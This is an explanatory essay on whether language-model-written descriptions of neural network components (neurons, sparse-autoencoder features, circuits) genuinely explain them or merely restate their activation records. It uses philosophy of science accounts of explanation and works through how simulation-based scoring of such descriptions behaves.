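# Do automated natural-language descriptions of model components explain them or restate them?

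## Model components, written descriptions of them, and the question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment (a "token") in its vocabulary is to come next. The steps of that computation come from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions. Engineers can follow the resulting network's arithmetic exactly, but they mostly cannot explain how it produces its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

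Language models now do much of the second step. A researcher gives one model data about a component of another model, and it returns a short English description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". It is an open question whether such a description explains the component or only restates the data.

### Neurons, activations and features

A component is any internal part of a model that researchers study, whether a neuron, a feature, an activation vector or a circuit. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word only for parts built into the network, such as neurons, and call features and circuits "abstractions". The wider definition is convenient because people write the same sort of text about all of them. But unlike a neuron, which exists whether or not anyone looks for it, a feature depends on the method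 used to find it and the data given to that method.

A language model processes text in layers. Most layers contain a block that multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second table. A neuron is one of those intermediate results. It has one value for each token, and by the usual convention it "fires" when that value is positive. A component's activation is the value it takes while the model processes a given input, which is a single number for a neuron and a list of numbers, or vector, often with thousands of entries, for a whole layer. When a model reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", each layer has such a vector at each token, and the final layer's vector at the last token determines the prediction "Austin".

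Describing neurons one at a time by what each responds to works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them with the superposition hypothesis. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. If a model has to represent many more things than it has dimensions, and only a few of them come up in any one text, it can represent each with its own direction at the expense of a little interference. A single neuron then contributes to many directions, each of which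 involves many neurons. Sharkey and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

A feature, then, is a direction in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction of an activation x as a weighted sum:

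x̂ = b + f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + f_F(x)·w_F

Here each w is a direction, each f(x) is the strength (zero or more) with which that direction is present in x, F is the number of directions, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖wᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

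Templeton and colleagues trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these recovered at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest set responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. It responds to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it.

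Neither of those two formulas includes a term for meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training could meet its objective equally well if no human could make sense of any of the directions. A person or a model adds the name "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which the direction is most active and writing down what they share.

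### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out some computation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph, the part of a graph of the model's whole computation that remains after removing whatever was irrelevant to the output of interest. A standard example is the question of what the capital is of the state containing Dallas. In several models, researchers have found one group of components that brings up Texas and another that leads from Texas to its capital, so the model takes two steps when it might have stored the answer directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues find such circuits with an attribution graph, whose arrows carry estimates of how much each component contributed to the next. They then group the nodes that seem to play similar roles and name the groups.

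In an intervention, researchers set a component to a chosen value while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

### Why models write the descriptions

Most descriptions are based on a record of a component's activity. For a neuron or a feature, this is usually a handful of text snippets on which the component was most active, with the activation marked at each token. Some researchers also include the tokens that the component makes more or less likely as output. A person can read one such record in perhaps a minute.

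Models have far too many features for people to describe by hand. At a minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to describe the largest feature set that Templeton and colleagues trained. About 65 per cent of those features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but describing the rest would still take about a century, for one layer of one model. Each circuit takes longer to annotate than a feature. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) put the human labour at one to two researcher-hours per graph. Their automated version describes each feature and sorts the descriptions into named groups. It costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585. It found a group for the intermediate step (the state, or in half the cases the country) in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one.

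Models took over from people in writing these descriptions because they cost less. That is a good reason, but it has no bearing on whether the descriptions are true. Patel and colleagues are modest about the accuracy of theirs. They treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, and they report that on arithmetic problems their labels were too coarse to capture structure that other researchers had already found.

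### From fixed labels to free text

The first automatic labels came from fixed lists of concepts, not from language models. Network Dissection (2017), a method for vision networks, used a set of images in which every region was already annotated with a concept from its list. For each neuron, it compared the regions where the neuron was active with the regions annotated with each concept, and chose the concept that matched best. Its successor, Compositional Explanations (2020), allowed logical combinations of concepts from the list. Both methods could use only concepts that were already on the list.

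In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) described neurons in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. They took the 15 images that most strongly activated each neuron, masked everything but the active regions, and asked three people what the regions had in common. They collected 60,000 annotations for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and trained a captioning model on them. To describe a new neuron, the system looks for a phrase d that scores high on log p(d | E) − log p(d), where E is the set of active regions. The first term is high when a person would be likely to use the phrase for those regions, and subtracting the second penalises phrases that people would use for any neuron. In practice they gave the second term a smaller weight, because at full weight the phrases stopped being fluent. One neuron was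 active on grass near animals but not on grass without them. The system described it as "grass around animals", which no fixed list of objects would have contained. The system also mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes. Hernandez and colleagues noted that the active regions do not completely characterise what a neuron does in the wider network, a reservation that applies to nearly all later work.

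Researchers began using language models to describe the components of other language models in 2023. OpenAI's *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It then scored each description by having GPT-4 try to predict the neuron's activity from it, a procedure that has since become standard. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, possibly in part because some neurons are polysemantic, and a short phrase can hardly describe a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were expected to be easier to describe, and model-written descriptions of the features scored better than descriptions of the neurons.

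Automated description came later for circuits. At the end of 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still listed the fully automatic description of arbitrary circuits as an open challenge. In April 2026, Arora and colleagues offered a complete pipeline in which one model describes each group of components and another scores the description.

The most recent method does not use the record of examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a whole activation vector in a few short paragraphs and a second model to reconstruct the vector from those paragraphs. Earlier systems of this kind learned from questions whose answers researchers already knew, while this one learns from how accurately it reconstructs the vector. The paragraphs can contain plainly false claims about the input.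 In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce the number of such claims, but also found that long training can make the paragraphs less useful for some of the auditing tasks people want them for.

### Three questions about a description

OpenAI and Fraser-Taliente et al. call these texts explanations, Hernandez et al. call them descriptions, and people who work on circuits often call them labels. "Explanation" is the most common name but the least suitable, because it assumes that the texts explain the components, which is the point in dispute. "Description" is neutral because it covers any text about a component, whether or not the text explains it.

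The question is whether a reader learns anything from the description that was not already in the record. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron is active on full stops, and GPT-4 writes that it is active on full stops. The neuron might help the next word begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The description fits both cases because it is based only on the record, which also fits both. OpenAI conceded that its descriptions cover a correlation and leave out downstream effects. Still, a description that holds for untried inputs is more useful than a list of inputs already tried, so it would be too quick to call every description a mere repetition.

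Another question is whether the description has a definite meaning without further interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says that earlier tools "don't speak for themselves" and need trained researchers to interpret their output, and claims that the new one does speak for itself, "literally". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also counts it as an advantage that people can read the texts without first inspecting examples, though it adds that false claims in the texts do not become rarer with training. But a reader still has to apply an English text to cases. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature whose automatic label seemed partly wrong after someone looked at its strongest activations, which suggested verbs that take a body part as an argument. That correction is itself a description,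 and a reader must still decide which verbs it covers. The general worry is familiar to philosophers from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a sign needs an interpretation before it means anything, the interpretation is another sign and needs one as well. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), which applies Wittgenstein to interpretability, states the worry as "There is no rule of the rule", but concludes that interpretation is useful even though it is makeshift.

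An account based on interventions might do better. In the Dallas experiment, the intervention changed the model's answer to "Sacramento", and it would have done so whatever anyone had written about the feature. The experiment could therefore have exposed a wrong hypothesis, whereas checking a description only against the record it came from may not reveal an error. So Šekrst and Geld treat the experiment as the best standard available. But they note that it takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, and that the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the original. A further difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is that someone chose to call the feature "Texas", and the changed answer is evidence for that name only to someone who already has a view about what a Texas feature should do.

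## What separates an explanation from a restatement

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a statement an explanation, and their answers can be used to test descriptions of model components. As an invented example, suppose a model is given twenty snippets of text in which a neuron is active on words such as "Monday" and "Friday", and it writes the description "this neuron fires on names of days". Suppose also, for now, that the description is true.

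### Opium's power to cause sleep

The usual example of a failed explanation comes from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In its closing scene, a mock examination, a physician asks a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate replies that it contains a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the chorus declares him worthy of the profession.

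Anyone who grants that opium puts people to sleep has already granted that it has the power to do so. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a passage that *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009) reproduces, describes the trick as grammatical. The candidate replaces a concrete predicate ("puts people to sleep") with an abstract noun, which changes the language but not the thought. The only way to test the answer is to give people opium and see whether they fall asleep, which is the observation that prompted the question.

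Still, the answer gives some information. It places the cause in the opium, which rules out that patients sleep only because they expect to. It also implies that the next dose will have the same effect. Generative Science's *Scientific Explanation of Dispositions* points out that scientists usually take a bare power of this kind as a sign that they have more work to do, because they expect to find some structure behind it. In the case of opium, they found morphine and the receptors in the nervous system that it binds to.

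Saying that the neuron fires on names of days "because it is a day-of-the-week neuron" has the same fault as the candidate's answer. Researchers can make this mistake without noticing, because they use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for the property of the input that it corresponds to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace this ambiguity through the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. "The model has a days-of-the-week feature" can therefore sound like the discovery of a cause when it only repeats that something in the model responds to days of the week. The original description is more informative because it covers every name of a day, including any that did not appear in the twenty snippets, and a single "Thursday" on which the neuron did not fire would refute it.

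### Bringing an event under a regularity

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, the *explanandum*, is a sentence describing the phenomenon. Its premises, the *explanans*, are general laws and usually some particular conditions. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips before it rises. The laws of thermal expansion imply the dip, given that the glass warms and expands before the mercury does.

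They set four requirements. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the premises must include a law that the argument really needs, they must be open to test by experiment or observation, and they must be true. The description of the neuron fits the pattern easily:

- Law: this neuron fires whenever the current word is the name of a day.
- Condition: the eleventh word of the text is "Tuesday".
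- Conclusion: the neuron fires at the eleventh word.

On this account, the description, if true, explains why the neuron fired at the eleventh word. It could also have been used to predict the firing. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened. A bare list of the twenty snippets would not have supported the prediction.

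It is less clear that the description counts as a law. Some generalisations are true only by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example of a school board whose members in 1964 were all bald. Membership of the board does not explain anyone's baldness. Hempel and Oppenheim count a generalisation about one particular object, such as this neuron, as a law only if it follows from laws that mention no particular object. The description does not indicate what those more general laws would be.

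A more serious objection is that an argument can meet all four requirements and still cite something irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant. The same could be true of the neuron. English writers capitalise the names of days, so if the neuron fires on every capitalised word, it also fires on names of days. The argument about the eleventh word would still be sound, but the neuron would fire on that word because it is capitalised, whether or not it names a day.

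The account also allows explanations to run in the wrong direction. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun imply the length of its shadow, and the shadow's length and the angle imply the pole's height, but the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. Likewise, if the neuron fires only on names of days, its firing implies that the word names a day but doesn't explain why the writer chose that word. Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes.

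### Changing the neuron and taking it apart

James Woodward's interventionist account (2003) connects causes with answers to the question "what if this had been different?" Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives its core definition: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed.

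A researcher can change the input to test whether a neuron that is active on "Tuesday" responds to names of days or to capital letters. "Table" has a capital letter but does not name a day, and "tuesday" names a day but has no capital. If the neuron is inactive on "Table" and active on "tuesday", it was not responding to the capital letter. A description that still holds after such changes has some causal content, because it correctly predicts what the neuron would have done if the input had been different.

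But we can't tell from the description what the model would have done if the neuron's activity had been different. If someone set the neuron to zero while the model read "the day after Tuesday is", the model might still output "Wednesday". Millière and Buckner compare this possibility to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, although the pond doesn't use the word. The description is likewise compatible with the neuron's activity carrying information that the model doesn't use.

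Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter standard for saying that an activation *represents* a property, such as being the name of a day. First, the activation must carry information about the property, which is all that the description "fires on names of days" claims. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the task. Third, it must be possible to mislead the model by copying the activation into a run on a different input.

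Interventions show that one thing makes a difference to another, but they may leave open how it does so. That question is central to the account that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000. They hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the parts and activities organised to produce it. Philosophers in this tradition contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which describe the phenomenon accurately without capturing its causal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a species entry in a bird guidebook. The entry may be entirely accurate, but it doesn't explain why the bird looks or behaves as it does.

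A mechanistic account of the neuron would begin with its weights and identify which directions in the incoming vector increase its value. It would then identify the earlier components that supply those directions when the model reads "Tuesday", and the later components that respond to the neuron. The neuron's description includes none of this, and adding more example words would not supply it.

The same description could still be one step in a mechanistic explanation of something else. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as Williams and colleagues stress. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity in one explanation and ask in another how the opening and closing of ion channels causes it. Both levels are mechanistic. In an explanation of how a model continues a list of weekdays, "this neuron fires on names of days" could be a good step, provided that the other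 steps showed what the firing does.

### Which question, and whose

On the pragmatic view, which Bas van Fraassen developed, an explanation is an answer to a question asked in a particular context. *Notes to Scientific Explanation* (Woodward and Ross 2021) describes a radical form of this view, in which some dependence on context remains even after the context is made explicit. In a weaker form, whether a description answers a question is a matter of fact once we have stated the question exactly. The weaker form is enough to settle most disputes about the neuron.

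The description "this neuron fires on names of days" helps explain why the neuron fired at the eleventh word of a text, because it places that event in a general pattern. But it only repeats the question if we want to know why the neuron fires on names of days. The same description can therefore be an explanation or a restatement depending on the question, so we can't tell which it is from its wording alone.

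Hempel and Oppenheim ran into this problem with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Newton's laws imply Kepler's laws and explain them. Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law about gases also imply Kepler's laws, but deriving them this way would be a pointless "explanation" of Kepler's laws by Kepler's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not state a general criterion for distinguishing the two kinds of derivation. Similarly, we could derive the neuron's pattern from the statement "this neuron fires on names of days and the one beside it fires on names of fruit". The statement covers more than the pattern, but deriving the pattern from it would not help anyone understand the pattern.

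An explanation can overlap in content with what it explains without being a restatement. Hempel and Oppenheim showed that whenever an explanation of a particular event depends on particular conditions as well as laws, those conditions already contain part of the content of the conclusion. To that extent, every ordinary explanation of an event uses part of the event to explain that same part, and they saw no principled limit on how much of this to allow. The dormitive virtue fails as an explanation because it contains nothing beyond the overlap.

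The word "explanation" has two senses, which adds to the confusion. In the ontic sense, an explanation is whatever in the world is responsible for the phenomenon. A neuron's weights and incoming activations would be the explanation of its firing even if nobody described them. In the epistemic sense, an explanation is whatever lets someone understand the phenomenon. This is usually a text, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, it can be a mental representation in cognitive science.

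In the ontic sense, an explanation is the mechanism itself, so no text is an explanation, not even the best physiology textbook. A description of a model component can therefore be faulted for failing to convey the mechanism, but not for being only words. It is also a mistake to infer from the fact that a network contains an explanation of its behaviour that a readable text about the network must have captured it.

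Readability is poor evidence that a description explains anything. Hempel and Oppenheim warned that familiarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound explanation. Their example was the "entelechy", a vital force that some biologists had invoked to explain living things. The vitalists had no laws about entelechies and no way to test claims about them. Physicists have both for gravitational fields, which are just as invisible. The description "names of days" is much more familiar than a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a reader may feel that it makes sense of a neuron for that reason alone.

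### How much to demand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability must have four properties. It must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. It must be *ontic*, which for them means it refers to real entities and not to convenient idealisations. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning it follows a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. And it must be *falsifiable*.

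The description "This neuron fires on names of days" is model-level and falsifiable. It is arguably also ontic, because the neuron is a real part of the network, though a direction found by a sparse autoencoder would be a harder case. But the description does not meet the causal-mechanistic requirement at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness, the degree to which the intermediate values that an explanation implies at each layer match the model's actual activations. The description fails here too, because it implies something about one neuron in one layer and nothing about the rest of the network.

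Millière and Buckner also require an explanation to identify mechanisms. They call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to think one can settle what a language model is capable of by pointing out that it only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices. Both descriptions are true, but neither identifies the causal mechanisms in dispute. Millière and Buckner add that a complete mathematical description of the network, as one enormous composite function, would not by itself explain the network's behaviour in a specific context.

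In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had made the same point about weights. Anyone who has a trained network's full set of weights and elementary operations has a complete description of it, but they knew of nobody who felt they understood how such a network worked. They think such a description lacks compactness. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody had found a comparably short set of rules for networks that recognise objects in photographs. Engineers could not readily compress these networks below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. But compactness is not enough. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

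Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short account of such a network could be complete enough to perform the network's task. If they are right, every readable description leaves a great deal out, so incompleteness alone does not make "names of days" a bad explanation. We should judge it by whether it leaves out the part that someone asked about.

This is one reason to think that explanation in general doesn't require a chain without gaps. Ordinary explanations are full of gaps. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, "my knee hit the desk" explains why the inkwell tipped over, though it mentions neither a law nor a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, and that people always interpret a network at a chosen level of precision. They offer their requirements as a definition of one field and do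 not claim that other work is useless.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want a mechanistic account of whole systems, but one of their examples supports a more lenient standard. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image did not explain why CLIP relied on labels at all. Once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, the mistake was easy to explain and predict.

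That finding is no more mechanistic in form than "fires on names of days", since it too states what some neurons respond to. It explained the mistake because the puzzle was about the classification, not the neurons, and because it was reasonable to assume that CLIP relied on those neurons when it classified images. Without that assumption, the neurons might have had no effect on the classification. So a description of what a component responds to can explain a model's behaviour, but only when combined with a causal claim that the description does not contain. The requirements of Ayonrinde and Jaburi are too strict for explanation in general, but about right for anyone who claims to have explained how a model computes something.

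### A scale with four steps

These accounts differ on where explanation begins, but their starting points can be ordered by what a reader can do with a text about a component.

| Step | What a reader can do with the text | Example for the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats the record | Recall cases that someone has already observed | "Active on 'Monday' in one snippet and on 'Friday' in another" |
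| 2. Predicts new activity | Anticipate when the component will be active on untried inputs | "Fires on names of days" |
| 3. Predicts the effects of interventions | Anticipate how the output will change if someone sets the component to another value | "With this neuron at zero, the model no longer answers 'Wednesday' when asked for the day after Tuesday" |
| 4. Shows how the effect comes about | Follow the parts and connections that produce the effect | "These earlier components activate the neuron on 'Tuesday', and it activates this later one, which makes 'Wednesday' more likely" |

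A description reaches a step only if its claims at that step are true, so an invented mechanism ranks below an accurate prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim would accept a lawlike statement at step 2 as the explanation of a single activation. On Woodward's account, a description must reach at least step 3 to explain anything the model does, and Machamer, Darden and Craver would require step 4. Scores for how well descriptions predict activity bear on step 2, while causal abstraction, a formal comparison between a network and a simpler algorithm, bears on steps 3 and 4.

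A description can reach step 3 without reaching step 2. For example, someone might discover that raising a neuron's value makes a model mention weekdays without knowing which inputs activate the neuron.

Steps 1 and 2 are the hardest to tell apart because the same words can express either. "Fires on names of days" may be shorthand for the twenty snippets, or a claim about every name of a day in any text the model processes. Testing the larger claim requires text that the explainer was not given.

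## How descriptions are written and scored from records of activity

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied an OpenAI procedure to GPT-2 XL. Most tests of a description on new text are variations on that procedure.

### From excerpts to a score

The procedure uses a *subject*, which is the model under study; an *explainer* model, which writes the descriptions; and a *simulator* model, which predicts activity from them. In the OpenAI project, the subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

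1. The researchers run the subject on a large sample of text and record every neuron's activation at every token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the sample was 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, from the subject's own training data.
2. For each neuron, they take the five excerpts with the highest activations and give them to the explainer as a list, in which each token stands beside its activation. The explainer returns a short text, such as "names of days".
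3. They give this text to the simulator along with excerpts that the explainer has not seen. The simulator does not get the activations. It predicts one for each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. They compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the description's score.

The correlation is Pearson's:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the true activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

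Take the neuron from the previous section and six tokens of text:

| Token | the | Monday | was | Friday | and | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "names of days" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2.67. The numerator is 71.3 and the two sums in the denominator are 61.3 and 87.3, so r = 71.3 / √(61.3 × 87.3), or about 0.97.

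The simulator missed "May" completely, but this barely lowered the score. If the description had been "names of days and months" and the simulator had predicted 3 for "May", the score would have been 0.997. The predictions for the two days were also too high, which hardly affected the score because a correlation ignores the overall size of the numbers. Predictions of 90 and 70 would have given the same score as 9 and 7. A description scores well if it picks out where the neuron is most active, even if it leaves out whole classes of words that the neuron responds to weakly.

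A restatement can score just as well. A simulator given the description "the words 'Monday' and 'Friday'" would make the same six predictions and get the same 0.97. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the text contains another day. Suppose the next token is "Tuesday", and the simulator predicts 8 for it from "names of days" and 8 for every capitalised word from "capitalised words".

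| Description | Score on the six tokens | If the neuron is active on "Tuesday" (7) | If the neuron is inactive on "Tuesday" (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of days | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| The words "Monday" and "Friday" | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Capitalised words | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

So the score can show that a description has reached step 2 of the scale, where it predicts new activity, only if the test text happens to include cases where a generalisation and a list would predict different activity.

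The correlation takes no account of the model's output. If later layers ignored the neuron entirely, its description could still score 1.

OpenAI also had a score that does involve the output. In *ablation scoring*, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in notes for a university class, researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes:

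score = 1 − E[ D(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x)) ] / E[ D(m(x, n = μ), m(x)) ]

In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal set of next-token probabilities on a text x, s(x) is the simulator's prediction for neuron n, and μ is the neuron's average activation. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E is an average over texts. The score is 1 if the output doesn't change, and 0 if the predictions do no better than holding the neuron at its average. OpenAI mostly used the correlation instead because it took much less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy.

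Ablation scoring penalises mistakes that affect the output. But even a perfect score would only mean that the predicted activations can replace the real ones, so the description would still be at step 2.

### What the OpenAI scores looked like

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of its descriptions scored at least 0.8, which is well under 1 per cent of the total. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a cheaper simulator, the average score was 0.12. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and in larger subject models. They rose with the size of the explainer, but GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

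OpenAI reported that most of the neurons with high-scoring descriptions were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 failed to make sense of many interesting neurons. It suggested that some neurons might represent concepts for which people have no words. It also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail badly on text unlike the test text.

One response was to look for directions in a layer's activation space that are easier to describe than neurons. OpenAI started from random directions and adjusted each one so that its activity matched the simulator's predictions more closely. In layer 10, the adjusted directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The higher score is hard to interpret because the procedure chose the directions for their scores. It shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe in English,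 but not that the model uses them.

The choice of test excerpts also affects the scores. A typical neuron is rarely active, so a random sample contains few activations to predict. OpenAI therefore often tested descriptions on a mix of random excerpts and excerpts with very high activations, a method known as "top-and-random" scoring. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated the scoring on random excerpts alone and found much lower scores, though features from sparse autoencoders still scored higher than the alternatives.

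In August 2023, OpenAI found that its code had used a slightly different version of the function that computes GPT-2's activations, according to a notice in the project's documentation, copied by Ecosyste.ms. The errors were small, with a median of 0.009 in the smallest GPT-2. But the bug could not have been detected from low scores, because the explainer's examples and the true values in the test came from the same faulty record.

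Human ratings do not seem to be a much stricter test. In the paper by Lee and colleagues, five co-authors rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 with OpenAI, and gave them between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 on average. Descriptions of neurons from the same group averaged only about 0.22 in simulation. The cheaper simulator may account for some of the gap. But the raters judged each description against a display of the neuron's activations, and a description written from top excerpts is bound to look good beside them. *Beyond Top Activations* argues that crowdsourced ratings in general are unreliable for this reason, since they typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

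Feldhus and Kopf point out that the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score might reflect its skill at spotting patterns and not the quality of the description. The best way to address this is to test the method on components whose function the researchers already know. In SASC, a related method from Microsoft Research, a language model summarises the phrases that most activate a component, then writes new text to fit the summary, and the researchers check whether the component is more active on that text. Singh and colleagues built artificial components with known functions, and SASC recovered the right description for 88 per cent of them. With heavy noise or a restricted set of texts, it still recovered about 67 per cent. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are somewhat inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the functions. Even so, a method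 that only restated its examples would not do this well. SASC works when there is a simple function to find, but most neurons in GPT-2 XL may not have one.

### Cheaper scores

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that simulation scoring for a million features would cost $4,700 with GPT-4o mini and $96,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With simpler scores, the estimates were $125 and $2,540.

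The simpler scores treat a description as a yes-or-no test for whether a feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that little is lost this way. A sparse autoencoder's feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so most of the variation in its activity is between "off" and "on". They give four scores of this kind:

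- **Detection.** A language model reads the description and several passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. It doesn't have to say where in the passage this happens.
- **Fuzzing.** Each passage has some tokens marked. The model decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is really active. Of the four, this comes closest to simulation.
- **Surprisal.** A good description z should make an activating passage x easier to predict. For each passage, researchers compute log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃), where p is the probability that a language model gives the passage and z̃ is a fixed dummy description. The difference should be larger for passages that activate the feature.
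- **Embedding.** A small model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the activating passages should lie closest to the description, as in a document search.

A description that names the right tokens but leaves out the context the feature also requires tends to score higher on fuzzing than on detection. EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with high *recall* because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but low *precision* because it also covers many others. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall because it misses "stop" after "won't".

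Simulation mostly misses the first kind of mistake, and so do the scores that need less compute if the non-activating passages are random. Very few random passages contain "stop", so they rarely expose a description that wrongly includes every "stop". EleutherAI asked a model to write ten sentences to fit each description, and for a large share of the descriptions, the sentences did not activate the feature. It also proposed making the test harder by drawing the non-activating passages from features with similar directions, but this needed more work.

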